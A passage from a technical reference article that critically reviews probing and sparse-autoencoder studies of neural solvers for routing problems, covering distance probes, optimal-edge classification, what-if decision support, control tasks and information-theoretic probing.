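| Attention Model (3 encoder layers) | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| POMO (6 encoder layers) | 0.988 | 0.897 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| LEHD (6 decoder layers) | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from spatial relations in the early layers to "strategic reasoning" in the later ones. They note one exception, a slight fall in AUC over LEHD's last two layers, and suggest that more complex strategies might have emerged there. The results support a more modest description, that in later layers distance becomes somewhat harder for a linear probe to extract and the optimal edge becomes easier to tell from the greedy one.

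Part of the fall in distance scores could also come from the probe, because its product terms combine only matching entries of the two nodes' embeddings. If deeper layers spread a node's location across different entries, the probe's score would fall even though the decoder could still compute the distance.

POMO's distance score falls furthest, and Zhang and colleagues regard this as a weakness of deep encoders. They suggest that when later solvers feed distances directly into the attention layers or adjust the output by distance, this makes up for what the deeper layers lose. That may be right, but across the three solvers a higher distance score doesn't go with better tours. On 100 nodes, the Attention Model has the highest last-layer R² with product terms but the longest tours, while POMO has the lowest R² and much shorter tours.

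Zhang and colleagues also repeated the probes at intervals during training. For the Attention Model and POMO, AUC on the second task and tour quality both improve fastest in the first epochs. LEHD reaches its best AUC at the start of training, and they do not establish what it learns afterwards that helps it choose nodes.

Each epoch in these experiments includes a lot of training. Kool and colleagues trained the Attention Model on 1.28 million instances per epoch for most problems. LEHD trains on a million solved instances per epoch, or nearly 1,000 updates at the batch size that Luo and colleagues used (this reference's own calculation). A high AUC after the first epoch could mean either that LEHD learned to tell the two kinds of edge apart within those updates or that its architecture makes them easy to separate before any training. Probing the untrained network would distinguish between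 these explanations.

### Optimal edges and greedy edges

The second task tests for what Zhang and colleagues call the avoidance of myopia. The greedy nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest unvisited node, which produces poor tours because it leaves behind nodes that the route must come back for later. In tests by Kool and colleagues on 100-node instances, its tours were 24.7 per cent longer than optimal.

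To build the data, Zhang and colleagues solved each instance to optimality with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They also ran the greedy rule from every starting node and kept the best tour. They then compared the two tours step by step until they found a node where the choices differed. In their example, the optimal tour goes from node 4 to node 3, while the greedy tour goes from node 4 to node 5, which is nearer. The pair (4, 3) gets the label 1 and the pair (4, 5) the label 0, so 10,000 instances give 20,000 pairs, half with each label.

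An instance can have several optimal tours, so the greedy edge might belong to one of them. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by solving each instance twice more, once with the greedy edge forced into the tour and once with the optimal edge forbidden. Both new tours had to be longer than the original. For 100 nodes, the exact solver took two to three days to process the 10,000 instances.

On 20-node instances, the last-layer embeddings with product terms give an AUC of 0.83 for the Attention Model and 0.86 for both POMO and LEHD. The initial embeddings give 0.49 without product terms and 0.52 with them. The paper is inconsistent about the baseline, a classifier whose only input is the edge's length. Its main text gives an AUC close to 0.5, while its appendix gives 0.64 and still calls that close to guessing. An AUC of 0.64 is well above chance, so the embeddings add about 0.2 to what length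 alone achieves, rather than the roughly 0.35 that a baseline of 0.5 would suggest.

The initial embeddings with product terms score only 0.52 on this task, but a more precise estimate of distance would have raised that score, since the true length reaches 0.64. Zhang and colleagues treat the low score as a second argument that the task has little to do with distance, because the same embeddings predict distance with an R² of 0.71. But that probe has a typical distance error of 0.13, which makes it little help in comparing two short edges. Both edges in this task are short, since one leads to the nearest unvisited node and the other belongs to an optimal tour.

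The choice of pairs raises a more serious difficulty. The greedy edge always leads to the nearest unvisited node, and where the two tours diverge, the optimal edge never does. A probe could therefore separate the two labels perfectly, without any information about the optimal tour, if the embeddings encoded whether a candidate is the unvisited node nearest to the current one. Edge length alone separates the labels much less well because the probe pools edges from many neighbourhoods, and a step of 0.1 can be long or short depending on how crowded the neighbourhood is. If the embeddings also encoded how crowded each node's surroundings are, the probe could correct for this and its AUC would rise.

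The high scores thus show that the embeddings contain something about the pair beyond the length of the edge, but this could be information about the route ahead or only the candidate's rank among the neighbours. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing the optimal edge with edges to other candidates at a similar distance, excluding the nearest neighbour. A probe that had only learned to reject the nearest neighbour would then score no better than chance.

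The AUC ranks the three solvers in the same order as their tour quality. On 100 nodes, it is 0.76 for the Attention Model, 0.80 for POMO and 0.85 for LEHD, and their optimality gaps for a single greedy tour are 4.5, 1.1 and 0.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as early evidence that probing can help explain differences in performance. With only three solvers, however, two unrelated rankings would agree by chance one time in six (this reference's own calculation).

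POMO's tours get noticeably worse on the 200-node instances, but neither of its probe scores falls. According to Luo and colleagues, the gap of POMO's best tour out of many rises from 0.13 per cent on 100 nodes to 1.5 per cent on 200. Its AUC stays at 0.80, and its distance R² with product terms rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.91. The ranking of the solvers by AUC is also the same at both sizes, with 0.76 for the Attention Model and 0.86 for LEHD on 200 nodes.

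### Demands, shared routes and a diffusion solver

For the CVRP, Zhang and colleagues designed two further tasks on instances with 20 and 100 customers. The first is to predict the sum of two customers' demands. The second is to decide whether two customers share a route in a near-optimal solution. They computed these solutions with HGS, a genetic search heuristic, because exact solvers cannot handle 100 customers.

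The probe recovers the sum of demands perfectly from the initial embeddings. The sum remains easy to decode after the last layer, where a probe on the two embeddings side by side has an R² between 0.87 and 0.96. A probe that receives only the product terms does much worse, with an R² of 0.35 for the Attention Model on 20 customers and 0.13 for POMO on 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the solver may no longer detect whether a demand exceeds the vehicle's capacity and may rely on the mask to check this.

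The low scores don't establish that. Whether a customer fits depends on its demand and the remaining capacity, which the decoder receives separately as part of its context. The sum of two customers' demands plays no direct part in that comparison. The decoder also computes each candidate's key as a linear function of its embedding, so it could extract demand about as well as the probe that scores 0.87 or more.

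On the second task, the final embeddings with product terms score well for all three solvers, but the solvers with higher scores produce worse routes. On 100 customers the Attention Model has the highest AUC, 0.93, but its routes are 7.3 per cent too long in tests by Kool and colleagues. LEHD has an AUC of 0.86 and a gap of 3.6 per cent, and POMO has an AUC of 0.80 and a gap of 0.7 per cent, both gaps as measured by Luo and colleagues. The comparison favours POMO, because its gap comes from the best of many tours and the other two come from a single tour, but the Attention Model still produces the worst routes of the three, although its embeddings best reveal which customers share a route.

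Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and call for probing tasks that follow CVRP performance more closely. *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support* (2026) aims to establish a systematic relationship, for the TSP, between a solver's quality and the usefulness of its embeddings for other optimisation decisions. The CVRP result is a reason not to assume such a relationship for every property and problem.

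The pattern across layers is also less regular for the CVRP. POMO's AUC for shared routes falls from 0.87 after the first layer to 0.80 after the sixth, so this supposedly high-level property becomes harder to decode in deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues report an AUC close to 0.5 for the distance-only baseline, which would be surprising if the pairs were chosen at random, since customers on the same route tend to be near one another. They must have chosen the pairs in a way that removes most of this tendency, but they say only that the selection is similar to that of the TSP task.

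To see whether their findings extend to another kind of solver, Zhang and colleagues probed DIFUSCO, which starts from a noisy guess at the set of tour edges and refines it with a graph neural network. They trained it for 20 epochs. Between the initial embeddings and the twelfth layer, R² for distance falls from 0.95 to 0.87, while the AUC for the optimal edge rises from 0.49 to 0.73. They point out that the transformers show the same two trends.

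The starting value of 0.95 deserves attention. No layer of the graph network has processed the instance at that point, so the score cannot come from an exchange of information between nodes in those layers. It is also too high for a linear projection of the coordinates, which gives at most 0.71 with product terms. A fixed nonlinear encoding of each coordinate, combined with product terms in the probe, would be enough to explain it. In DIFUSCO, then, distance is most decodable before the main part of the network has done anything. (For MatNet, a solver that receives a table of travel costs in place of coordinates, they ran additional controls with false labels, which bear on what the probe itself can learn.)

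### Probe error and the length of an edge

All the R² values for distance are for random pairs of nodes, which are on average about half the side of the square apart. A solver mostly chooses among nodes that are much closer. Kool and colleagues report an average optimal tour length of 7.76 for 100 nodes and 3.84 for 20, so the average edge is about 0.078 long with 100 nodes and 0.192 with 20. The root mean squared error of the probe on the last layer is large compared with these lengths.

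| Last layer, with products | Typical error, 20 nodes | Share of an average edge | Typical error, 100 nodes | Share of an average edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 0.066 | 34% | 0.044 | 57% |
| POMO | 0.112 | 58% | 0.080 | 103% |
| LEHD | 0.059 | 31% | 0.047 | 60% |

The shares are this reference's own calculation, as is the Attention Model's error on 20 nodes, which follows from its R². For every solver, R² is higher and the absolute error is smaller on 100 nodes than on 20. But the error grows relative to the length of the edges the solver has to choose, because those edges shrink faster than the error. For POMO, the typical error is as long as an average edge of the optimal tour, even with an R² of 0.90.

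At the start of a 100-node tour, away from the border, the nearest candidate is about 0.050 away on average and the second nearest about 0.075. If the probe's errors on the two distances are independent, normally distributed and of the typical size, it would order these candidates correctly about 65 per cent of the time for the Attention Model and LEHD, and 59 per cent for POMO, compared with 50 per cent for guessing (this reference's own calculation).

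The actual figures could be better or worse, because errors on short distances may differ from the average. R² shows almost nothing about those errors. Only 1.8 per cent of random pairs in the square are closer together than an average edge of the optimal 100-node tour, so short pairs barely influence either the fit or the score. A predictor that gave every distance above 0.15 exactly and output 0.1 for everything below would still have an R² of 0.999 (this reference's own calculation), the same as LEHD's score after its first decoder layer. Yet it would assign the same distance to every node within 0.15 of a given node, and a 100-node instance has six such nodes on average.

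These are the probe's errors, and the solver may recover distances more accurately from the same embeddings, because its decoder doesn't have to use the weights that suit a regression over random pairs. Exact distances also don't guarantee a good tour. The nearest-neighbour rule ranks the candidates by distance without error, yet its tours are much longer than the Attention Model's.

A more relevant score would measure how often a probe ranks the nearest few candidates correctly within each instance, or compute the error separately for pairs closer than, say, 0.15. Either would take little extra work, since the embeddings and true distances are already available. The 100-node TSP would also need more test pairs. If 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs are held out, only about 35 are shorter than an average tour edge (this reference's own calculation).

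## Geometric structure beyond pairwise distance

A good tour depends on more than the distances between pairs of nodes. The nodes on the convex hull are those that a rubber band would touch if stretched around the whole instance. An optimal Euclidean tour visits these nodes in their order around the hull, with detours into the interior in between. Askari and colleagues use this necessary condition to check the tours of neural solvers. They also found that the Attention Model and POMO sweep around the square in one direction while moving back and forth between outer and inner nodes. A solver that builds tours this way would benefit from embeddings that encode how far out each node lies.

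A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has named in advance. Narad and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder to split a TSP solver's embeddings into many directions, then looked at what each direction responds to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more properties than its embedding has entries by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A single entry therefore mixes several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that is meant to separate these properties. Its inner layer has more units, called features, than the embedding has entries, but only a fraction of them may be active for any one node.

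For an embedding $x$, the autoencoder first computes one activation per feature:

$$z = W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a direction, and the activation measures how strongly the embedding points along it. The next step keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero:

$$z_{\mathrm{sparse}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the k-th largest activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (Read literally, the formula also subtracts $\tau$ from the activations that survive.) The last step rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of the active features' output directions:

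$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} z_{\mathrm{sparse}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training minimizes the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, plus a small penalty on the total activation. It uses no labels such as "hull node".

Narad and his co-authors applied this to an Attention Model they had trained by reinforcement learning on uniform 100-node instances. The model's tours were about 1 per cent longer than optimal. They ran the model on 100,000 instances and collected the embeddings after the last encoder layer. Their feature dictionary is four times as wide as the embedding and allows a tenth of its features to be active per node. *Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, the group's online feature explorer, lists an embedding width of 256, which makes 1,024 features, with about 102 active per node (this reference's own calculation).

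The description uses 102 active features for 256 entries, so it is not very sparse. The group reports near-perfect reconstruction, but that is much easier to achieve with 102 active features than with about 10, which they also tried. They compared 24 settings and chose one based on its reconstruction error and how interpretable its features looked, and they concede that this choice needs a more systematic evaluation. The features' readability is therefore partly a result of the selection.

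### Hull nodes, clusters and dividing lines

To interpret a feature, Narad and his co-authors overlaid ten instances in one plot, coloured each node by the feature's activation, and judged the pattern by eye. Some features activate on nodes along the convex hull, some in what the paper describes as locally dense regions, and some on one side of a straight or curved line. The explorer calls these groups "I'm on the edge", "Focus on one spot" and "Linear separator", and has a fourth group called "Unclear / Mysterious".

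Position in the square could explain much of this. In uniform instances, the dense regions fall in different places each time. A patch bright at the same spot in all ten instances therefore indicates a response to location, and the explorer's name for this group fits that reading better than "cluster-sensitive" does. Position could also explain the hull features. A uniform 100-node instance has about 12 hull nodes on average, and about 19 nodes lie within 0.05 of a side of the square (this reference's own calculation). A feature that measured only closeness to a side would activate on most of the hull nodes and some of their neighbours, so in an overlay of a thousand points it would look much like a hull feature.

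Lines, borders and spots could all appear among the autoencoder's features before the solver had learned anything (this reference's own argument). Suppose a researcher trained the same autoencoder on the initial embeddings, which are linear projections of the coordinates. Each activation would be a linear function of the node's position, so it would exceed any fixed threshold on exactly one side of a straight line. Keeping only the k largest activations could then confine some features to a patch of the square, because a feature is inactive wherever at least k others are stronger.

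Comparing hull nodes with other nodes equally close to the border would show whether a feature responds to the hull itself. Training the same autoencoder on an untrained solver would show which patterns depend on the solver's training. The finding stated in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is a reason to make the second comparison. For routing solvers, Narad and his co-authors propose several checks, including a test of whether a feature predicts the next node once the coordinates are accounted for, and a comparison with simpler decompositions such as principal components.

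They also say that stability across random seeds still needs checking. They saw the same kinds of feature in several training runs, which is weaker evidence than finding the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one language model, changing only the random seed. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared between seeds. Autoencoders that keep the k largest activations, like the one for the TSP solver, depended more on the seed than an older type did. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating such features as a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

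A network built for a different purpose offers some loose support. In *Neural Solver Selection for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), an encoder that helps choose a solver for each instance discards most nodes. It tends to keep boundary nodes when an instance has no clear clusters, and a few representatives of each cluster when it does. This evidence again comes from a handful of drawings, but it suggests that the outline and the clusters summarise an instance well, whatever the task.

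Narad and his co-authors call their analysis primarily correlational, and it is mainly useful for the hypotheses it supplies. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets a suitable standard for turning such hypotheses into explanations: people must be able to understand them, test them in controlled experiments, and use them to intervene precisely in the model's behaviour. The TSP features partly meet the first condition but have not yet met the other two.

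### Which stop to drop, which edge to protect

In *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support* (February 2026), the same group used a TSP solver's embeddings to study what-if questions. Planners often want to know how the best route would change if the problem changed. The paper covers two such questions for Euclidean instances with 100 nodes. Node removal means finding the stop whose removal would shorten the optimal tour most. Edge forbidding means finding the edge of the optimal tour that, if forbidden, would lengthen the tour most.

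The exact answers require a lot of computation. For each instance, the group used Concorde to solve the original problem and then again for each of the 100 candidates. With 3,000 instances for node removal and 1,000 for edge forbidding, this makes about 400,000 exact solutions (this reference's own calculation). The probes learned to rank the candidates from the frozen embeddings of an Attention Model. For an edge, the input was the embeddings of its two ends and the absolute difference between them.

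The group tried three kinds of probe. The linear probe scores each candidate separately. The DeepSets probe also receives an average over all candidates, and the transformer probe uses attention to share information between candidates. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of test instances in which a method ranks the true best candidate first. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 per cent.

| Top-1 accuracy, Euclidean TSP, 100 nodes | Node removal | Edge forbidding |
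|---|---|---|
| Simple geometric rule | 44% | 54% |
| Local repair of the optimal tour | 63% | 67% |
| Transformer trained on raw geometry | 58% | 14% |
| Linear probe | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSets probe | 50% | 51% |
| Transformer probe | 62% | 46% |
| Transformer probe combined with a geometric method | 65% | 73% |

The simple rule for node removal picks the node farthest from its nearest neighbour. The rule for edges picks the edge whose shortest detour through one other node is longest. The repair methods start from the optimal tour. They remove a node by joining the nodes on either side of it, and remove an edge by making the exchange of two edges that adds the least length.

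Combining the probe with other methods gave the best results. For node removal, averaging the probe's scores with those of the transformer trained on raw geometry raised accuracy from 58 to 65 per cent. For edges, combining the probe with the repair method raised accuracy from 67 to 73 per cent. The embeddings therefore add information that these two methods miss.

The probe results alone are less impressive. On edges, all three probes scored below the simple detour rule. On nodes, the linear probe scored below the nearest-neighbour rule. The rise from 41 to 62 per cent came from using a more powerful probe on the same embeddings, and that probe also reached 50 per cent on an untrained encoder. The transformer trained on raw geometry did so badly on edges that beating it means little, since a one-line rule computed from the same coordinates scored 54 per cent. The edge test set had only 100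 instances, so the lead of 73 over 67 per cent is a difference of six instances.

### Real road networks and stricter baselines

A later version of the paper changes the data, the solver and the baselines, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. It uses travel costs from real roads, where the trip from A to B can cost more than the trip back, so the problem is an asymmetric TSP. The solver is RRNCO, a neural network designed for such costs. The group also tested the CVRP on road data and, for each task, compared the embeddings with raw inputs and with a local-repair heuristic.

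The results below are top-5 accuracies, the share of instances in which the true best candidate is among a method's five highest-ranked candidates. The embeddings column gives the accuracy of the best probe on embeddings alone.

| Top-5 accuracy, road networks | Raw inputs | Embeddings | Local repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node removal, asymmetric TSP, 100 nodes | 30.9% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Node removal, asymmetric TSP, 500 nodes | 34.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
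| Node removal, CVRP, 100 customers | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| Edge forbidding, asymmetric TSP, 100 nodes | 27.9% | 25.8% | 20.7% |
| Edge forbidding, asymmetric TSP, 500 nodes | 41.1% | 37.8% | 20.9% |

Embeddings alone beat raw inputs in only one of the five comparisons, which used 100 nodes. The margin was wide, but the heuristic came within about four points of the embeddings. The raw-input score is also suspiciously low, because raw inputs did slightly better with 500 nodes, even though the accuracy of random guessing drops from 5.1 per cent at 100 nodes to 0.9 per cent at 500. Part of the wide margin may therefore come from a weak baseline.

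At 500 nodes, raw inputs were better than embeddings for node removal, and giving the probe both, which yielded 33.4 per cent accuracy, did not help. For edges, both together worked best, reaching 29.7 per cent with 100 nodes and 46.0 per cent with 500, about two and five points above raw inputs alone. The group concludes that probes on solver embeddings perform best on a majority of the tasks, but this holds only if probes that also receive the raw inputs are counted. On the CVRP, no method did much better than random guessing, which scores 4.4 per cent.

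The group also tried a harder task, choosing five stops to remove together. There are too many combinations to label, so they trained a small policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the reduction in tour length after a new solve. On 100 nodes, the policy shortened tours by 12.0 per cent from raw inputs, 13.7 per cent from embeddings and 14.7 per cent from both, compared with 12.3 per cent for the local heuristic. On 500 nodes, the heuristic did best at 7.8 per cent, while the policy reached 7.2 per cent from raw inputs and at most 6.4 per cent from embeddings.

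This reversal with size fits the weakness that Luo and his co-authors see in fixed embeddings, though the experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

### Whether better solvers have more decodable embeddings

If probe accuracy rose reliably with solver quality, a probe that needs little compute could help engineers compare solvers, and better solvers would also provide better embeddings. The February version supports this relationship for a single architecture. The group trained Attention Models with 0.44, 1.10 and 3.10 million parameters and probed them every 2,000 training steps. The largest model produced the shortest tours, and its probes were the most accurate on both tasks.

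The relationship between tour quality and the linear probe's accuracy varies more within a training run. For the largest model, their rank correlation was 0.83 for node removal and 0.59 for edge forbidding. For the smallest, it was 0.77 and −0.45. The last value is negative because accuracy on edges rose early, from 19 to 26 per cent, then fell slightly while the tours kept improving. Also, any two quantities that both improve during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if neither depends on the other.

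The later version includes a comparison of finished solvers, which avoids that problem. It again uses Euclidean instances with 100 nodes and probes seven published solvers for node removal. Besides the solvers already described, these include Sym-NCO, which exploits the symmetries of routing problems in training, and GCN-Heatmap, a graph network that scores all edges at once.

| Solver | Optimality gap | Top-5 accuracy, node removal |
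|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 0.24% | 93% |
| POMO | 0.37% | 70% |
| Sym-NCO | 0.38% | 83% |
| LEHD | 0.56% | 40% |
| GCN-Heatmap | 1.57% | 73% |
| RRNCO | 3.82% | 83% |
| Attention Model | 4.57% | 60% |

LEHD has the least accurate probe in the table, although its gap is only an eighth of the Attention Model's. RRNCO, which was trained for road networks rather than the kind of problem tested here, has a gap of almost 4 per cent but ties for the second-best probe. Across the seven solvers, the rank correlation between shorter tours and more accurate probes is about 0.41, far below the 0.79 required for significance at the 5 per cent level with so few solvers (this reference's own calculation).

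The group obtained the 40 per cent figure for LEHD by probing the output of the solver's small encoder, and they note that this may understate what the decoder contains. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast between encoder and decoder for distance. The 40 per cent therefore describes one early stage of LEHD, while the gap of 0.56 per cent describes the whole solver.

The accuracies are also imprecise. The comparison used 100 instances, and the reported means and spreads match three test splits of ten instances each. If so, LEHD's probe found the best stop in 12 of 30 cases and the Attention Model's in 18 of 30, a difference that chance could easily produce (this reference's own calculation). The group advises treating these results only as an indication of direction.

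Better evidence comes from an experiment that compared RRNCO solvers whose routes were about equally good. The group trained the solvers first on solved instances (supervised training) and then by reinforcement learning, varying the amount of each. Probe accuracy still differed between solvers, and the linear probe was most accurate after a small amount of supervised training. The training method can therefore change what a probe recovers without much change in route quality.

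In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) found a case where better decodability came with worse routes. He trained solvers for 16 variants of the vehicle routing problem with 50 customers, whose instances may have time windows, a distance limit or other constraints, and probed the encoders to see whether they represented which constraints were active. One type of decoder masks every stop that would break a constraint. The other masks only visited customers, so the solver has to learn the constraints from a penalty in training.

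With the same graph-based encoder, the constraint score (averaged over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.36 with the full mask and 0.50 with the weak one, while the average gap rose from 1.54 to 2.91 per cent. A solver without the full mask has more need to represent the constraints, which may be why they were easier to decode, but its task is also harder. Among the three solvers with the full mask, the pattern was reversed, and the solver with the lowest constraint score had the longest routes. Probe accuracy may therefore be useful for comparing solvers of similar design on the same task, but it is a poor guide for comparing different designs.

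### Decision support without evidence of use

For a planner, a what-if probe only has to rank the candidates correctly on new instances. The correct ranking comes from solving each changed problem, so it is a property of the routing problem, not the network. The solver never has to choose a stop to delete, and the probe's ranking would be just as accurate if the solver's decoder ignored every part of the embeddings that the probe relies on.

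Suppose a dispatcher has 100 stops and must drop one. Trying every option means solving 100 new routing problems. In the February experiment, the combination of probe and raw geometry ranked the best stop to drop among its top five in 93 per cent of test instances. At that rate, solving only the five problems on the shortlist would find the best stop about 93 per cent of the time, with a twentieth of the work (this reference's own calculation). The dispatcher can check the shortlist with the exact solver and does not need to know how the network builds its tours.

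A dispatcher who uses a probe needs its test results on instances similar to their own, because a probe fitted to uniform points may fail on a road network. The probe also needs refitting whenever retraining changes the embeddings. An engineer who wants to know why the solver built a bad tour needs evidence that the decoder uses the information the probe recovers, which an accurate ranking alone does not provide.

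## Separating the probe's work from the network's

An encoder computes its embeddings from the instance, so they can contain nothing about distance that the instance does not already contain. Anyone with the coordinates could make the probe's prediction too, by running the encoder first. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. If $X$ is the instance, $H$ its embeddings, and $D$ the distance between two given nodes, rounded to a few decimals, then

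$$I(D; H) \le I(D; X)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The right-hand side is as large as it can be because the coordinates determine every distance.

The initial embeddings hold as much information about distance as the coordinates do, because the projection that produces them can almost always be reversed. They therefore almost certainly contain distance, and a probe measures how easily a predictor of its kind can extract it. Training may have made this easy, but the probe may also have memorised answers, or layers with random weights may already transform the coordinates helpfully.

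### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, for parts of speech. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word type gets a random tag and keeps it in all sentences. If "harbour" draws the tag for verbs, it counts as a verb wherever it occurs, in the training data and the test data alike. The tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can do well only by learning which tag belongs to which word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

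$$\text{selectivity} = \text{task accuracy} - \text{control accuracy}$$

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* reports that a multilayer probe with common settings reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe reached 97.2 and 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26.0. Although the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, the multilayer probe's result is weaker evidence about ELMo, because its high control score shows that it can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words.

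Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than those on the second, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective, and Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not make the multilayer probes more selective, but other forms of regularisation did.

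However, the control score depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that replaces the separate probe with a learned prompt to the language model. This method scored 74.48 per cent on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it would be the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that embeddings can help with random labels, which control tasks assume they cannot. A random tag still depends on which word it is, so an embedding that identifies the word clearly makes the tag easier to memorise.

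### Why shuffled labels are a weaker check

Zhang and colleagues probed MatNet on the asymmetric TSP, first with true labels and then with two kinds of false label. MatNet computes two embeddings for each node from the table of travel costs, one for the node's row and one for its column. The probe used the row embeddings of nodes i and j to predict the cost from i to j, or their column embeddings to predict the cost from j to i. With true labels, R² rose from below 0.2 after the first layer to about 0.5 after the last.

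| Label for the pair (row embeddings) | R² |
|---|---|
| Cost from i to j | about 0.5 |
| Cost from j to i | 0.25 |
| Cost of an unrelated trip from the table | −0.02 |

They take the last score as a baseline, which shows that the probe could not learn distances from random labels, but no probe could have. If a label has nothing to do with the two nodes, nothing learned in training helps on new pairs, and even a probe that memorises every training pair scores zero or less. A least-squares probe with 256 inputs, fitted to 8,000 pairs with noise as labels, would be expected to score about −0.03 (this reference's own calculation). The result confirms that the test pairs were separate from the training pairs, but it would have been the same for a trained network, an untrained one, or a table of random numbers.

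A control task differs only in that its labels repeat. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which would also cover MatNet's unrelated costs. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word keeps its label, so what the probe memorises in training helps it in the test. The control score measures how much the probe can memorise only when labels repeat in this way.

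The same weakness affects a smaller experiment on job-shop scheduling, the problem of ordering operations on machines. A probe distinguished pairs of operations in the required order from pairs that violate it with an AUC of 1. When Zhang and colleagues mislabelled valid pairs as violations, the AUC fell to 0.5. Both classes then contained valid pairs, so no probe could have told them apart.

The swapped direction is the more informative of MatNet's two controls. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the drop to 0.25 that the solver's two sets of embeddings capture the asymmetry of the costs. This is plausible, but how much of the 0.25 reflects the embeddings depends on how similar the costs in the two directions are in the data. If the embeddings held only the cost from i to j, a correlation of about 0.71 between the two directions would be enough to produce 0.25 (this reference's own calculation).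 The score of 0.5 for the correct direction also lacks a raw-input baseline. Some nodes have a high cost from everywhere, so a probe given only each node's average cost in the table might recover part of that 0.5 without any network.

### A control task for routing

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks require inputs that recur, as words do. Points in the unit square almost never recur, but many points fall in the same region, so a researcher could use regions to build a control task for distance. The following construction is this reference's own.

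1. Divide the square into a grid of 4 × 4 cells. Sixteen cells form 136 unordered pairs, counting each cell paired with itself.
2. Draw one random value for each pair of cells from the distribution of real distances, and keep it fixed across all instances, in training and in testing.
3. Label each pair of nodes with the value for their two cells. If node 3 lies in the top left cell and node 7 in the bottom right one, their label might be 0.18, and so is the label of every other pair from those two cells.
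4. Fit the same probe to the same embeddings twice, once with true distances and once with these values, and subtract:

$$\text{selectivity} = R^2_{\text{distance}} - R^2_{\text{control}}$$

With 8,000 training pairs, most pairs of cells occur about 60 times, often enough for a flexible probe to memorise their values. The expected scores on raw coordinates, averaged over many random draws of the values, are as follows.

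| Probe on raw coordinates (this reference's own calculation) | Distance R² | Control R² | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Concatenation with products | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Multilayer perceptron, with enough units and data | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

In the middle row, the probe with products is highly selective before any network has processed the coordinates. So although a control task can rule out memorising, high selectivity cannot show that the solver contributed anything.

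The objection in *Probing via Prompting* applies here too. If each of an embedding's 128 entries took its own arbitrary value in each of the 16 cells, the 128 products and the single-node terms could together reproduce all 136 labels exactly. The probe's control R² would then rise from 0.03 to 1 (this reference's own calculation). Real embeddings vary more smoothly with position, but a layer that marks regions sharply would still raise the control score and lower the selectivity, even if it encoded distance just as well.

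A finer grid reduces this problem. With 8 × 8 cells there are 2,080 pairs, and the same probe could explain at most about 9 per cent of the variance of their values, no matter how the embeddings mark the cells. The training set would have to grow so that each pair of cells still occurs several times. The extra data is easy to generate, because a single 100-node instance contains 4,950 pairs of nodes and labelling them doesn't require a solver.

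### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the whole idea of preferring selective probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. A probe $q$ that assigns probabilities to the possible values of a property $T$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(T; H) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid H)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H_q(T \mid H)$ is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe has a smaller loss and brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find.

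To compare embeddings with something simpler, they define a gain over a control function $c$, which reduces the embedding to a more basic description, such as the identity of the word:

$$G = I(T; H) - I(T; c(H))$$

For distance in a routing problem, the obvious basic description is the pair of coordinates. They already determine the distance, so the gain in mutual information over them can never be positive, for any solver, layer or training method. Pimentel and colleagues' argument is sound, and it shows that mutual information is the wrong measure of what a routing solver learned. A useful measure has to account for how hard the distance is to extract.

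### Description length

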